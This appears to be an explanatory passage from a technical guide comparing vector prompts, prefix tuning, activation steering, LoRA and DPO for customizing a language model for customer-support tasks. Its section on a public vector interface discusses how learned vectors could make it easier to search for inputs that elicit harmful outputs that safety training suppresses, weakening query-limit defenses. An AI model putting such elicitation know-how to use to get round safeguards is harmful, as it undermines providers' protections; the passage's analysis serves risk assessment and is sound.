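Yang and colleagues also compared the model's attention at layers 12 and 20, out of 32, when it was given a TextGrad prompt and when it was given 32 learned vectors. With the text prompt, tokens in the task input attended mainly to their neighbors and only sparsely to the prompt. Much of the attention went to the marker at the start of the sequence, a common pattern in transformers called an attention sink. With the vector prompt, tokens throughout the input attended to many of the learned vectors at both layers, and the sink weakened. They conclude that text prompts behave like ordinary parts of the sequence, while vectors act as "persistent control signals" that can make use of more training data.

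The leveling-off may be due more to TextGrad than to text in general. Gradient descent can slightly adjust every number in the prompt in response to every example, whereas TextGrad has to express each lesson as a sentence. Another text method, such as retrieving the most similar labeled examples for each input, might have benefited from more data, but Yang and colleagues did not test one. SST-5 probably also favors vectors, because the boundary between "positive" and "very positive" depends on the labelers' habits, which are hard to describe, while many refund rules, such as choosing the complaint with the larger sum, fit in one sentence.

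The vectors also came from gradients, which customers of a closed model do not have. Yang and colleagues reply that they used gradients only to measure the interface's capacity. They call the result a "diagnostic upper bound" on what vectors can do, and expect better black-box methods to come closer to it. The distinction is fair, but nobody knows how to find the best possible text prompt, so the experiment has no equivalent upper bound for text and compares well-optimized vectors with whatever text one program found.

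The lack of a comparison with LoRA matters more for the support company, because anyone who can train a vector prompt with gradients also has the access needed to train an adapter on the same messages. The experiment is a reason for the company to try vectors when its text prompt stops improving, but not to prefer them to LoRA.

### What a prefix cannot change

Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, identified a limit that follows from the arithmetic of attention. At position i, an attention head's output tᵢ is the average of the values of the tokens it can draw on, weighted by the share of attention each receives. Now put a single learned vector s in front, and let αᵢ be the share of attention that it attracts. The new output is

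tᵢ′ = αᵢ W_V s + (1 − αᵢ) tᵢ

where W_V is the model's fixed matrix for computing values. The prefix adds a constant vector, W_V s, and shrinks everything else by the same factor. If a head gives "charged" twice as much attention as "twice", it still does so after the prefix arrives. A longer prefix offers more directions to add, but it cannot change those proportions either. Fine-tuning can, because it changes the matrices that compute them.

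The formula suggests a simpler explanation for Yang and colleagues' attention maps. A learned vector affects the output in proportion to αᵢ, so training will tend to produce vectors that receive high attention. We would expect any successful prefix to show the dense pattern, so the pattern is weak evidence that vectors offer a better kind of control.

Petrov and colleagues showed the consequences in small transformers. They trained one to sort digits in ascending order, then tried to make it sort them in descending order. Full fine-tuning reached 85% accuracy, while prefix tuning stayed at 0%. The model had learned to attend to the smallest digits first, and no prefix could reverse that. They trained another model on four tasks (sorting up, sorting down, adding one and adding two) without indicating which task to do. A prefix of just one vector could then select any of the four, with 90%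 to 98% accuracy.

A prefix could also combine skills that the model already had. With a prefix, a model trained on the same four tasks learned to sort in ascending order and then add one, with 93% accuracy. It reached only 1% on a task it had never practiced, which required counting how often each digit appeared. Petrov and colleagues then gave a smaller model a LoRA adapter with as many trainable parameters as a 12-vector prefix. The adapter reached 92% on the counting task and the prefix 0%, so the number of parameters cannot explain the failure.

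These results apply to text prompts too, since any text prompt is a vector prompt and any vector prompt can be written as a prefix. But the exact limit holds only for a single attention layer. In a deep model, the constant added at one layer changes the input to the next, so it can change where later layers attend, though less flexibly than fine-tuning can. Petrov and colleagues acknowledge that they mostly studied toy problems and leave open how far the limits affect large models. They also softened their main claim, that prefix tuning is "strictly less expressive" than full fine-tuning, by changing "strictly" in an earlier abstract of *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* to "potentially" in the 2024 revision.

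Several later proofs seem to contradict them by showing that a fixed transformer can approximate any function in a broad class if it receives the right prefix. Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers*, point out that these proofs use transformers with weights designed for the purpose. In one such construction, memorizing two question-and-answer pairs would take a prompt of more than 10^(10^640) numbers. *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (2026) extends the approach to models with random weights. Even then, a proof that a suitable prompt exists does not mean that training will find it, as *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures* (2025) notes about the earlier results.

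Meyer and colleagues prove that, for any transformer, the number of input-output pairs the model can reliably learn from a prompt grows at most in proportion to the prompt's length, and that each model has a ceiling that no prompt length can overcome. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) reaches a compatible conclusion by treating a pretrained model as a predictor that has seen many tasks and uses the prompt to infer which one it faces. Some target tasks cannot be achieved through such inference and require changes to the weights.

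A vector prompt should still be able to sort refund requests. Llama can already understand a complaint and choose a category, so the vectors only have to select that skill and adjust the boundaries between labels. LoRA is better suited to tasks that depend on a skill the model didn't learn in pretraining, such as decoding a warehouse's private notation.

### Activation steering

Activation steering relies on the observation that many concepts correspond roughly to directions in a model's activations. Ostermann and colleagues argue that the correspondence only needs to be approximate for steering to work.

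Suppose the company wants warmer replies to customers. Staff collect examples of warm and neutral replies, run them through the model, and record the activations at one layer. The simplest method, difference-in-means, calculates

v = (average activation for warm replies) − (average activation for neutral replies)

While the model writes, the server replaces each activation h at that layer with h + mv, where m is the strength. Staff choose the layer and the strength by trying several of each on development messages. If m is too small, the tone hardly changes, and if it is too large, the replies stop answering the customer. Steering is a poor fit for refund sorting because it uses the same v for every message, while the correct label varies from message to message.

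In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared steering with prompting and fine-tuning on 500 concepts, using Gemma 2 models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. For each concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, they generated 144 training examples, half of which expressed it. The model then answered general instructions while being steered towards the concept. A language model gave each answer three grades from 0 to 2, for including the concept, addressing the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades, so it is zero if any grade is zero. For the steering methods, Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths per concept, chose the best on half of the instructions and reported scores on the other half.

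| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Text prompt written by a language model | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoReFT (trained low-rank changes to activations) | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Full fine-tuning (20 concepts only) | 0.68 | not tested |
| LoRA | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1 (one trained steering vector) | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.16 | 0.17 |

Each score averages the results from two layers. Prompting did best overall and gained the most from the larger model. Increasing the strength of any steering method made the models worse at following instructions.

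A vector's score depended heavily on how Wu and colleagues found it. ReFT-r1, which trains one vector both to detect a concept and to produce it, scored more than twice as high as difference-in-means. Another vector, trained only to make the example responses more likely, averaged just 0.03, so training a vector does not guarantee a high score.

Difference-in-means did much better at detecting concepts. It scored 0.94 on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, while asking a language model scored 0.93. The company might therefore find the "warm reply" direction more useful for checking drafts than for changing them.

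AxBench probably makes prompting look somewhat better than it is. Its concepts come from automatically generated labels, which Wu and colleagues note often describe particular words instead of broader ideas. Such concepts are easy to request in a prompt, for example by asking the model to mention a bridge. A gradual change of tone is harder to specify in text and might suit steering better.

The sparse autoencoders in the last row are networks that break activations down into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers can use one of these features as a steering vector. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that AxBench underestimated sparse autoencoders. When they selected and labeled the features using supervised data, steering came close to LoRA's score on the same benchmark. This is a substantial improvement, but LoRA scored well below prompting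 on AxBench.

Companies may also want to control several traits at once. If they find each vector separately and add them all, one can disturb the activations that another depends on. *Controllable and Explainable Personality Sliders for LLMs at Inference Time* (ICML 2026) describes how to prevent this by finding the vectors one at a time, each from activations that the earlier vectors have already changed. Users can then mix traits such as extraversion and agreeableness by adjusting one strength for each, with no further training. Tests with a language-model judge and a standard personality questionnaire showed the intended shifts. Neither test measures whether a support reply is correct, so the company would still need its own test set, including checks that steering has not changed which requests the model refuses.

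### The case for a public vector interface

Yang and colleagues want model providers to accept vector prompts through their public APIs. Customers could send, store and reuse a fixed number of vectors, but would still have no access to weights, gradients or activations.

As of late 2026, no major provider of closed models appears to accept vectors from customers. Yang and colleagues and Park and colleagues both treat text as the standard input for closed models, but neither paper reviews providers' interfaces one by one, so the evidence is indirect. A smaller service that hosts open models may well accept vectors. The "embeddings" endpoints that many providers sell only convert a customer's text into vectors for uses such as search.

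Security is one likely reason for providers to hesitate to offer a vector interface. Yang and colleagues argue, without a formal proof, that vector and text interfaces are "risk-equivalent" under comparable access. They assume an attacker who can send queries and read outputs but cannot see inside the model, and a provider that limits and monitors queries. Such an attacker can learn only from the outputs, whether the queries are text or vectors. Vectors may make a search for particular outputs more efficient, but they don't give the attacker another source of information.

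The argument is fairly convincing about the theft of information stored in a model, but much less so about misuse, in which someone gets the model to produce harmful output that its training normally suppresses. An attacker doesn't need a new output channel to do this, only an easier way to find an input that works, and Yang and colleagues concede that vectors may provide one. If a provider's defense depends partly on limiting the number of queries, a more efficient search weakens it. Providers also lose the ability to read what a customer has sent.

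Work by Petrov and colleagues adds to the concern. When they gave LLaMA-7B each of its 32,000 tokens as a one-token prompt, it produced 24,426 different continuations. When they varied a single vector instead, they found 46,812 without searching exhaustively. Those continuations were not harmful, and longer text prompts could produce many more, so the experiment shows only that vectors give finer control over a short input.

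Their theory suggests that a prompt mostly brings out skills the model already has. This would limit the damage if safety training removed dangerous skills, but Petrov and colleagues think it often only masks them, because text prompts can still bring them out. In that case, a more powerful way to elicit skills would also make misuse more powerful. Nobody seems to have measured how much the risk would grow on a commercial model, so "risk-equivalent" is best treated as a hypothesis for providers to test before they open such an interface.

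A provider could avoid much of the problem by training the vectors itself from customers' examples and keeping them on its own servers. It could then inspect the training data and test each vector prompt before use. Customers could no longer search for their own vectors, and the service would be much like hosted fine-tuning. The support company faces the same choice on a smaller scale. Its own staff can use vectors with little added risk as long as shoppers send only text, but it should be more careful about letting the shops it serves upload their own.

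## Changing the weights with LoRA and direct preference optimization

The labeled messages that train a vector prompt can also train weights, which avoids the limits on what a prompt can do with a fixed model. A team can use LoRA and DPO together, although people often treat them as alternatives. LoRA determines which parameters training changes, while DPO provides the training objective.

The simplest objective is supervised fine-tuning. Each training example pairs an input with one correct output, and training makes that output more probable, as it does for a vector prompt. This suits refund sorting, where each message has one right label. When the model writes replies to customers, many answers are acceptable and some are better than others. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) points out that people often find it easier to say which of two answers is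 better than to write an ideal one. Direct preference optimization (DPO) learns from such comparisons.

### How an adapter changes a layer

Full fine-tuning replaces a layer's weight matrix W with W + ΔW, where ΔW contains as many numbers as W. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, guessed that the change a task needs is much simpler than W itself, so that the product of two thin matrices could represent it. With an adapter, the layer computes

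h′ = Wh + (α/r)BAh

W stays frozen. The matrix A turns the 4,096 numbers in the incoming activation h into only r numbers, and B turns those r numbers into a change to the output. The rank r therefore limits how many features of the activation the adapter can respond to, and training determines which ones. The constant α controls the adapter's strength.

Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B. Since BA is then zero, the model initially behaves exactly like the base model. Starting both matrices at zero would not work, because each matrix's gradient is proportional to the other matrix, so neither would ever change.

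Dividing by r keeps the early updates about the same size at any rank, so a team can try another rank without searching again for a learning rate, which controls the size of each training step. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret*, from September 2025, reports early learning curves so similar across ranks that the researchers worried a bug was making their code ignore the rank.

An adapter for a matrix with d inputs and k outputs has r × (d + k) numbers. For Llama 3.1 8B at rank 16, that gives:

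| Matrix in each layer | Inputs × outputs | Numbers in the adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Attention query | 4,096 × 4,096 | 131,072 |
| Attention key | 4,096 × 1,024 | 81,920 |
| Attention value | 4,096 × 1,024 | 81,920 |
| Attention output | 4,096 × 4,096 | 131,072 |
| Feed-forward gate | 4,096 × 14,336 | 294,912 |
| Feed-forward up | 4,096 × 14,336 | 294,912 |
| Feed-forward down | 14,336 × 4,096 | 294,912 |
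| Total for one layer | | 1,310,720 |

The 32 layers together need about 41.9 million numbers, or 84 MB at 16 bits each, while the base model takes up 16 GB. An adapter that covers fewer matrices can be much smaller. At rank 8, an adapter for only the query and value matrices would have 3.4 million numbers, close to the figure that Park and colleagues give for this model.

### Merged and separate adapters

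After training, the company can compute W + (α/r)BA once for every matrix and save the result. The merged model has the same shape as the base model and runs at the same speed. But each merged copy takes up 16 GB, so 50 tasks would require 800 GB. Storing the 50 adapters separately takes only 4.2 GB, plus 16 GB for one copy of the base model.

For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix at rank 16, a separate adapter adds less than 1% to the number of multiplications. The slowdown can be larger because the server also has to load the right adapter and run many small operations. In 2021, Hu and colleagues considered it difficult to batch requests for different tasks together, but serving programs such as vLLM now do this routinely.

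The company could also try merging the adapters for several tasks into one model. Park and colleagues report that merging usually performs worse than training one model on all the tasks together, and is mainly useful when the original training data is no longer available. Ostermann and colleagues describe combining LoRA adapters cleanly as an unsolved problem.

### Memory and arithmetic during training

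Much of the memory LoRA saves is in the optimizer, the program that updates the weights. The usual optimizer, Adam, stores two running averages for every weight it trains. If weights and gradients use 16 bits each and each average uses 32, full fine-tuning of an 8-billion-parameter model needs about 96 GB, not counting activations. A rank-16 adapter needs about 0.5 GB in addition to the 16 GB of frozen weights. Hu and colleagues found that LoRA cut GPT-3's training memory from 1.2 TB to 350 GB.

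LoRA also needs less arithmetic. For each weight matrix, full fine-tuning does three multiplications of roughly equal size. One produces the layer's output, one passes the error back to earlier layers, and one calculates how W should change. LoRA replaces the third with much smaller calculations for A and B, so Thinking Machines Lab estimates that it needs slightly more than two-thirds of the arithmetic of full fine-tuning.

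LoRA does not always speed up training. Hu and colleagues saw a 25% speedup on GPT-3, but *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) found that standard LoRA software tended to train more slowly than full fine-tuning at the same batch size (the number of examples used for each update).

### From preferences to the DPO loss

Before DPO, the usual way to train on preferences was reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers trained a separate reward model to predict which answers people would prefer, then trained the language model to produce answers with high predicted rewards. Rafailov and colleagues showed that DPO could reach the same goal without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

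Let R(x, y) be the reward for answering message x with reply y. The reinforcement learning objective is to maximize

average of R(x, y) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

π is the model in training and π_ref is the reference model, usually a frozen copy from before preference training. The KL divergence is the average of log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] over replies that π produces, and it measures how far the model has moved from the reference. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty for this divergence. Without the penalty, the model could learn to produce strange replies that the reward model scores too highly.

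This problem has an exact solution. Define a new model

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(R(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever total makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*)

averaged over messages. Z(x) does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never below zero, so the best possible π is π* itself. In other words, the ideal model starts with the reference model's probabilities and raises those of high-reward replies.

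Nobody can compute Z(x), because it is a sum over every possible reply. But taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the ideal model:

R(x, y) = β log[π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

Rafailov and colleagues then used the Bradley–Terry model of preferences. It assumes that people prefer reply y_w to reply y_l with probability σ(R(x, y_w) − R(x, y_l)), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ). Both replies answer the same message, so the Z(x) terms cancel in the subtraction. Replacing π* with the model in training gives the DPO loss for one pair:

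L = −log σ(β log[π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log[π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)])

The loss is easy to calculate. The training program runs both models on both replies, adds up the log-probabilities of each reply's tokens, and adjusts π to reduce the loss.

Suppose a shopper asks about a double charge. One draft reply confirms the refund and gives a date, and another apologizes at length without answering. Staff prefer the first. When training starts, π and π_ref are identical, so both log-ratios are 0 and the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.693. Later, the preferred reply has a log-ratio of +2, which makes it about 7.4 times as probable as under the reference model. The rejected reply has a log-ratio of −3, which makes it about a twentieth as probable. With β = 0.1, the margin between them is 0.1 × (2 + 3) = 0.5, so the loss falls to −log σ(0.5), or about 0.474.

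The size of the next update also depends on the margin. The gradient contains the factor βσ(−margin), which falls from 0.050 at the start to 0.038 for this pair. Pairs that the model ranks wrongly therefore have more influence than pairs it already ranks correctly. When Rafailov and colleagues raised the probability of preferred summaries and lowered that of rejected ones without this weighting, the model repeated the word "when" over and over.

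In the original DPO experiments, which used models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as reinforcement learning at controlling sentiment, summarizing posts and answering single questions. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) names simpler implementation and more stable training as DPO's main advantages over reinforcement learning.

### When both replies become less probable

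The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. In the double-charge example, log-ratios of −4 and −9 would give the same margin of 0.5 and the same loss of 0.474 as +2 and −3, but the preferred reply would be only about 1/55 as probable as before training. The lost probability would have gone to other replies, which nobody has compared.

This can happen when two drafts are similar, because a weight change that makes one less probable tends to make the other less probable too. The KL penalty in the original objective does little to prevent this, since the DPO loss is computed only on replies in the training pairs.

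The loss and the share of pairs that the model ranks correctly can both improve while the problem gets worse, so the company should plot the two log-ratios separately. (Rafailov and colleagues' published code returns both, multiplied by β.) If the preferred reply's log-ratio keeps falling, staff should read some newly generated replies and consider lowering the learning rate or stopping training earlier. They can also directly penalize any fall in the preferred reply's probability by adding the supervised objective for that reply to the DPO loss.

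### When an adapter matches full fine-tuning

Thinking Machines Lab compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, using ranks from 1 to 512 and searching for the best learning rate in each case. LoRA learned as quickly as full fine-tuning and reached the same final loss when the adapter covered all the layers, especially the feed-forward ones, and had enough capacity for the information in the training data.

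The original LoRA experiments adapted only the attention matrices, and many later projects copied this choice, which now looks like a mistake. On Llama 3.1 8B, an attention-only adapter with 250 million trainable parameters did worse than a feed-forward adapter with 240 million, so a lack of parameters does not explain the gap.

Capacity is harder to measure, but a rough estimate is enough for refund sorting. Thinking Machines Lab cites earlier work in which networks stored about 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, a rank-16 adapter could store about 84 million bits. Choosing one of six labels conveys at most 2.6 bits, so the labels on 1,000 messages carry at most 2,600 bits. Even 5,000 written replies of 150 tokens each, at about 1 bit per token, come to 750,000 bits. The company is very unlikely to exceed an adapter's capacity.

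Reinforcement learning needs even less capacity, because each attempt at a problem shows only whether the answer earned the reward, which is roughly one bit of information. In the experiments on mathematics problems, rank-1 adapters matched full fine-tuning.

LoRA learns less well than full fine-tuning when there is much more to learn. Biderman and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on code and mathematics, using either instruction tuning or continued pretraining. Instruction tuning used question-and-answer collections of about 73 million tokens for code and 103 million for mathematics, while continued pretraining used up to 20 billion tokens of ordinary code or mathematical web pages. The table gives the highest percentages of programming or school mathematics problems solved.

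| Training | LoRA, rank 256 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Code, instruction tuning | 49.8 | 49.7 |
| Mathematics, instruction tuning | 63.4 | 64.2 |
| Code, continued pretraining | 22.4 | 26.3 |
| Mathematics, continued pretraining | 20.3 | 29.3 |

Rank mattered for code even in instruction tuning, where adapters of rank 16 and 64 scored only 35.8 and 41.7 after four passes through the data. Biderman and colleagues found that the weight changes from full fine-tuning during continued pretraining on code had ranks 10 to 100 times higher than those of typical adapters. That may explain the gap, but a lower-rank solution may still have been possible.

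*Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge, 2026) describes experiments at the model-serving company Baseten on tasks closer to the support company's. The researchers trained nine models, including Llama 3.1 8B, on 5,000 examples from each of four customers' tasks, including customer support. They compared the methods by validation loss, which measures how low a probability the model assigns to the correct outputs in examples kept out of training. Full fine-tuning did at least as well as LoRA in all 72 comparisons, but LoRA achieved a median of 98% of full fine-tuning's improvement over the original model. On the customers' own quality measures, adapters for the 8-billion-parameter models matched or beat full fine-tuning.

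Many comparisons may still miss small losses. According to *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), earlier reports that the methods were equal often selected and scored models on the same data. With separate data and 10 to 20 repeated runs, LoRA trailed by 0.7 to 1.9 percentage points on tasks with more than 1,000 training examples. A gap that small would be hard to detect with the company's 400 test messages, and it doesn't seem to justify a 16 GB model for every task.

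### Forgetting

A model trained on one task often gets worse at others. Biderman and colleagues measured this with multiple-choice questions about everyday situations and school science. After instruction tuning on code, the fully fine-tuned model averaged 41.4%, compared with 50.9% for a model with a rank-64 LoRA adapter. The difference was much smaller after tuning on mathematics, with 55.9% for full fine-tuning and 56.7% for a rank-256 adapter. Higher-rank adapters generally learned more and forgot more. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) describes similar evidence that LoRA changes a model's token probabilities less than full fine-tuning does.

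But LoRA is not guaranteed to forget less. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) showed this by examining the trained weights. Any weight matrix can be split into a sum of simple parts, each with an input direction, an output direction and a strength. Full fine-tuning made small adjustments to the strongest existing parts, while LoRA often added strong new parts, which Shuttleworth and colleagues call intruder dimensions, with directions unlike any of the old ones.

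They then tested whether these parts caused the forgetting. In a Llama-2-7B model trained on mathematics with LoRA, they cut the strongest intruder in each matrix to 30% of its strength. This removed a third of the forgetting and lowered test accuracy by only 0.1%. Weakening ordinary parts of similar strength made the forgetting worse. High learning rates produced more intruders, and at the highest rates LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning.

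Shuttleworth and colleagues also trained a small model, RoBERTa, on six datasets one after another, merging each adapter into the weights before training the next. The intruder dimensions accumulated, and the model lost earlier skills faster with LoRA than with full fine-tuning. The support company can avoid this by training every adapter from the original base model and keeping the adapters separate. When it has new refund messages, it should retrain on the old and new data together instead of stacking another adapter on the last one.

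O'Neill and colleagues found no advantage for LoRA in this respect. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3 8B scored 0.78 on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions. Full fine-tuning on the support task lowered its score to 0.73 after two passes through the data and 0.34 after eight, and LoRA caused similar losses overall. Eight passes of training on any one customer's task also lowered scores on the other three customers' tasks by 0.05 to 0.44.

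Their LoRA learning rate of 10⁻³ was high, which might explain why their results differ from those of Biderman and colleagues. One of their comparisons fits this explanation, though it used only a single pair of runs. After eight passes over the support data with LoRA, the IFEval score was 0.15 with a constant learning rate and 0.39 with a gradually decreasing one, while validation loss was almost the same.

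Training can also penalize forgetting directly. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) describes LaLoRA, which estimates which weight changes would most damage existing skills and penalizes them. LaLoRA preserved about 4 percentage points more of the original performance than plain LoRA. A stronger penalty reduced forgetting further but made the model learn less, or more slowly.

How much this matters depends on the task. A separate adapter affects only the requests that use it, so an adapter that always outputs one of six refund labels can lose its general conversation skills without harming anyone. An adapter that writes replies needs those skills, so the company should test it on instructions that were not in its training data, such as a request to answer in two sentences.

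### Training the adapters

If the company labels another 1,000 messages for refund sorting, it can train on those and use the 200 development messages it has already labeled for validation, keeping the 400 test messages out of both. Messages from the same conversation should go into the same set, or the validation set will contain near-copies of training examples. Each example should have the same format as a live request, and the loss should count only the label's tokens so that the model doesn't learn to imitate customers.

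More data would probably help. When O'Neill and colleagues increased their training sets from 5,000 to 15,000 examples, validation loss fell by about 20% on one task and 8% on another. They also found that, for the same number of training steps, 10,000 different examples always gave a lower loss than 5,000 examples used twice as often.

A reasonable start for the adapter is rank 16 on all seven matrices with α = 32. O'Neill and colleagues preferred rank 64, but rank 16 raised the loss by only 0.003 to 0.006, meaning that the correct tokens became about half a percent less probable. Biderman and colleagues recommend setting α to twice the rank, which gives 32 here, and Shuttleworth and colleagues found less forgetting with α at twice the rank than with α fixed at 8.

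The learning rate needs more care, because published recommendations differ. Thinking Machines Lab found that LoRA worked best at about 10 times the rate for full fine-tuning, while O'Neill and colleagues found a ratio of about 33 and recommend a LoRA rate of 10⁻³. Biderman and colleagues' best rates were often between 5 × 10⁻⁵ and 5 × 10⁻⁴. Part of the disagreement probably comes from other settings. Biderman and colleagues used a larger α/r, which makes each step change the weights more. O'Neill and colleagues gradually lowered the rate during training, whereas Thinking Machines Lab kept it constant.

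The company could try learning rates of 10⁻⁴, 3 × 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³, with a batch size of 16 or 32, since LoRA sometimes performs poorly with large batches. It should not raise the learning rate much further, because at 3 × 10⁻³ Llama 3.1 8B did worse after training than before on all four of O'Neill and colleagues' datasets, at every batch size. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret* explains how to repeat Thinking Machines Lab's experiments with Hugging Face's open-source training library, so the company would not have to write its own training program.

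During training, the program should save a checkpoint (a copy of the adapter) after each pass through the data. A sign of overfitting is that the validation loss starts to rise while the training loss keeps falling. In O'Neill and colleagues' experiments with 5,000 examples, this happened after about two passes, but quality scores stayed level or rose through eight passes.

Validation loss and accuracy can disagree because loss also depends on the model's confidence. A wrong answer adds about 1.6 to the loss if the model gave the right label a probability of 20%, but 6.9 if it gave 0.1%. An overfitted model can therefore have a much higher loss without making more mistakes. For refund sorting, the company can use validation loss to compare learning rates, then choose the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy, taking the earlier one if two are close. The evidence for training longer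 is weaker than it looks, because O'Neill and colleagues' training examples had all been revised until they passed the same evaluation later used to score the models.

Writing replies needs another stage of training. The company would first train an adapter on good past replies, then have that model write two replies to each of several thousand messages and ask staff to choose the better one. It would continue training on these choices with DPO, using the model trained on past replies as the reference. The reference adds only a second 84 MB adapter, since both versions share the same base weights. Rafailov and colleagues' default settings are β = 0.1, batches of 64 pairs and a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. They trained all the weights, so an adapter will probably need a higher rate, perhaps 10⁻⁵ at first.

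Before release, staff score the chosen checkpoint on the test set and check that training hasn't weakened the model's safety behavior. They should store the adapter with its training data, settings, prompt format and the exact version of the base model, because the adapter's numbers are corrections to that version's weights. The company can then send a small share of live messages through the adapter and compare the labels with those from the existing prompt. If something goes wrong, the server can stop applying the adapter and return to the 2,000-token prompt on the next request.

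## Which approach performs better on the same task

The company has a refund-sorting prompt that scores 95.5%, and it can also train an adapter for the same job. A fair comparison would give both approaches the same model, labeled data and amount of tuning. Published comparisons rarely do all of this, and the result often depends on which approach had the better model, more labeled data or more tuning.

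### Trained models against untuned prompts

*Exploring different approaches to customize language models for domain-specific text-to-code generation* (Freire, Andaló and Detlefsen, 2026) compared prompting with LoRA on two small code models. GPT-4o wrote about 21,000 exercises with solutions for each of three areas: general Python, the machine-learning library Scikit-learn and the computer-vision library OpenCV. Few-shot prompts contained three of these exercises, retrieval-based prompts contained up to three that were similar to the problem being solved, and LoRA training used nearly all of them. The table gives the percentage of benchmark problems solved.

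| Model and method | Python (164 problems) | Scikit-learn (152) | OpenCV (10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder-1B, unadapted | 16.0 | 13.2 | 0 |
| Few-shot prompt | 14.6 | 3.9 | 10 |
| Retrieval | 14.0 | 4.6 | 0 |
| LoRA | 18.3 | 20.4 | 20 |
| DeepSeekCoder-1.3B, unadapted | 30.5 | 32.9 | 20 |
| Few-shot prompt | 39.0 | 28.9 | 0 |
| Retrieval | 39.6 | 29.6 | 20 |
| LoRA | 38.4 | 33.9 | 50 |

LoRA had the best score in five of the six comparisons, but some of the gaps were tiny, such as two and three problems on OpenCV. StarCoder showed the clearest difference on Scikit-learn, where it solved 31 problems with LoRA, 20 without adaptation, and only six or seven with examples in the prompt. DeepSeekCoder, the stronger model, did benefit from examples on general Python, so examples may help only models above a certain level of ability. The comparison was also uneven, because the prompts were not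 optimized automatically and the adapter covered only the attention matrices, which usually makes LoRA weaker.

*Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026) compares prompted GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with fine-tuned versions of BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT. The last three are encoders, small models that read a whole text at once and output a category but cannot write replies (the standard BERT has 110 million weights). The study therefore compares two kinds of model, not two ways of customizing the same model. Its scores are F1, which is high only if a model finds most of the texts that belong to a category and rarely applies the label to other texts.

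| Test | Training examples for the encoders | Best encoder | Best prompted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (film reviews, 2 labels) | 25,000 | 94.8 | 96.5 |
| SST-2 (sentiment of phrases, 2 labels) | 47,144 | 94.4 | 94.4 |
| AG News (topics, 4 labels) | 120,000 | 94.6 | 91.4 |
| DBPedia (types of entity, 14 labels) | 560,000 | 99.4 | 98.8 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best prompted model each time. It saw at most a few examples per label, in a prompt template that Valdes Gonzalez kept fixed. Both studies therefore compared a trained model with a prompted model whose prompt nobody had tuned on the same data. *Optimization before Evaluation* (2026) shows that leaving prompts untuned can change the conclusion even when all the competitors are prompted models. Optimizing each model's prompt often changed which one ranked first on a task, although it occasionally lowered a score.

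### Against current frontier models

A very small model can still beat a frontier model on a narrow task if it has enough good training data. Celikik, Peleteiro Ramallo and Morales (2026), in *Grammar Concept Annotation at Scale*, describe a system at Preply, an online tutoring company, that looks for 34 grammar concepts in transcripts of English lessons. Their strictest measure requires the model to name the right concept, mark the exact words and judge correctly whether the learner made a mistake. Precision is the share of the model's annotations that are right, and recall is the share of the human annotations that it found. These are the results on 689 utterances:

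| Model | Precision (%) | Recall (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, prompted | 67.8 | 62.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, prompted | 74.4 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, untuned | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, LoRA on raw GPT-5.4 annotations | 56.6 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, LoRA on cleaned and extended data | 82.7 | 85.2 |

The small model's performance depended on the quality of its training data. It did worse than GPT-5.4 when trained on GPT-5.4's raw annotations, and outperformed both frontier models only after training on about 187,000 reviewed and synthetic examples. GPT-5.4 also reviewed the annotations, with help from a grammar parser and a list of differences between each sentence and its correction. A GPT-5.4 prompt with the same information would have been a stronger baseline than the production prompt.

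On less specialized tasks, whether fine-tuning performs better can depend on which frontier model it is compared with. *When Rubrics Change* (2026) reports essay-scoring results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the support company's model. Fine-tuning the model worked much better than prompting it without examples. The best fine-tuned version had an F1 of 0.431, compared with 0.410 for GPT-5-mini and 0.450 for GPT-5, but both GPT models had higher accuracy.

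### The same 500 labels for every method

*Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (Šuppa and Kopčan, 2026) comes closest to a fair comparison. They took 24 published papers whose methods choose labels, scores or rankings, and replaced each method with Jev, a commercial model that takes a text and a question and returns a probability for each permitted answer.

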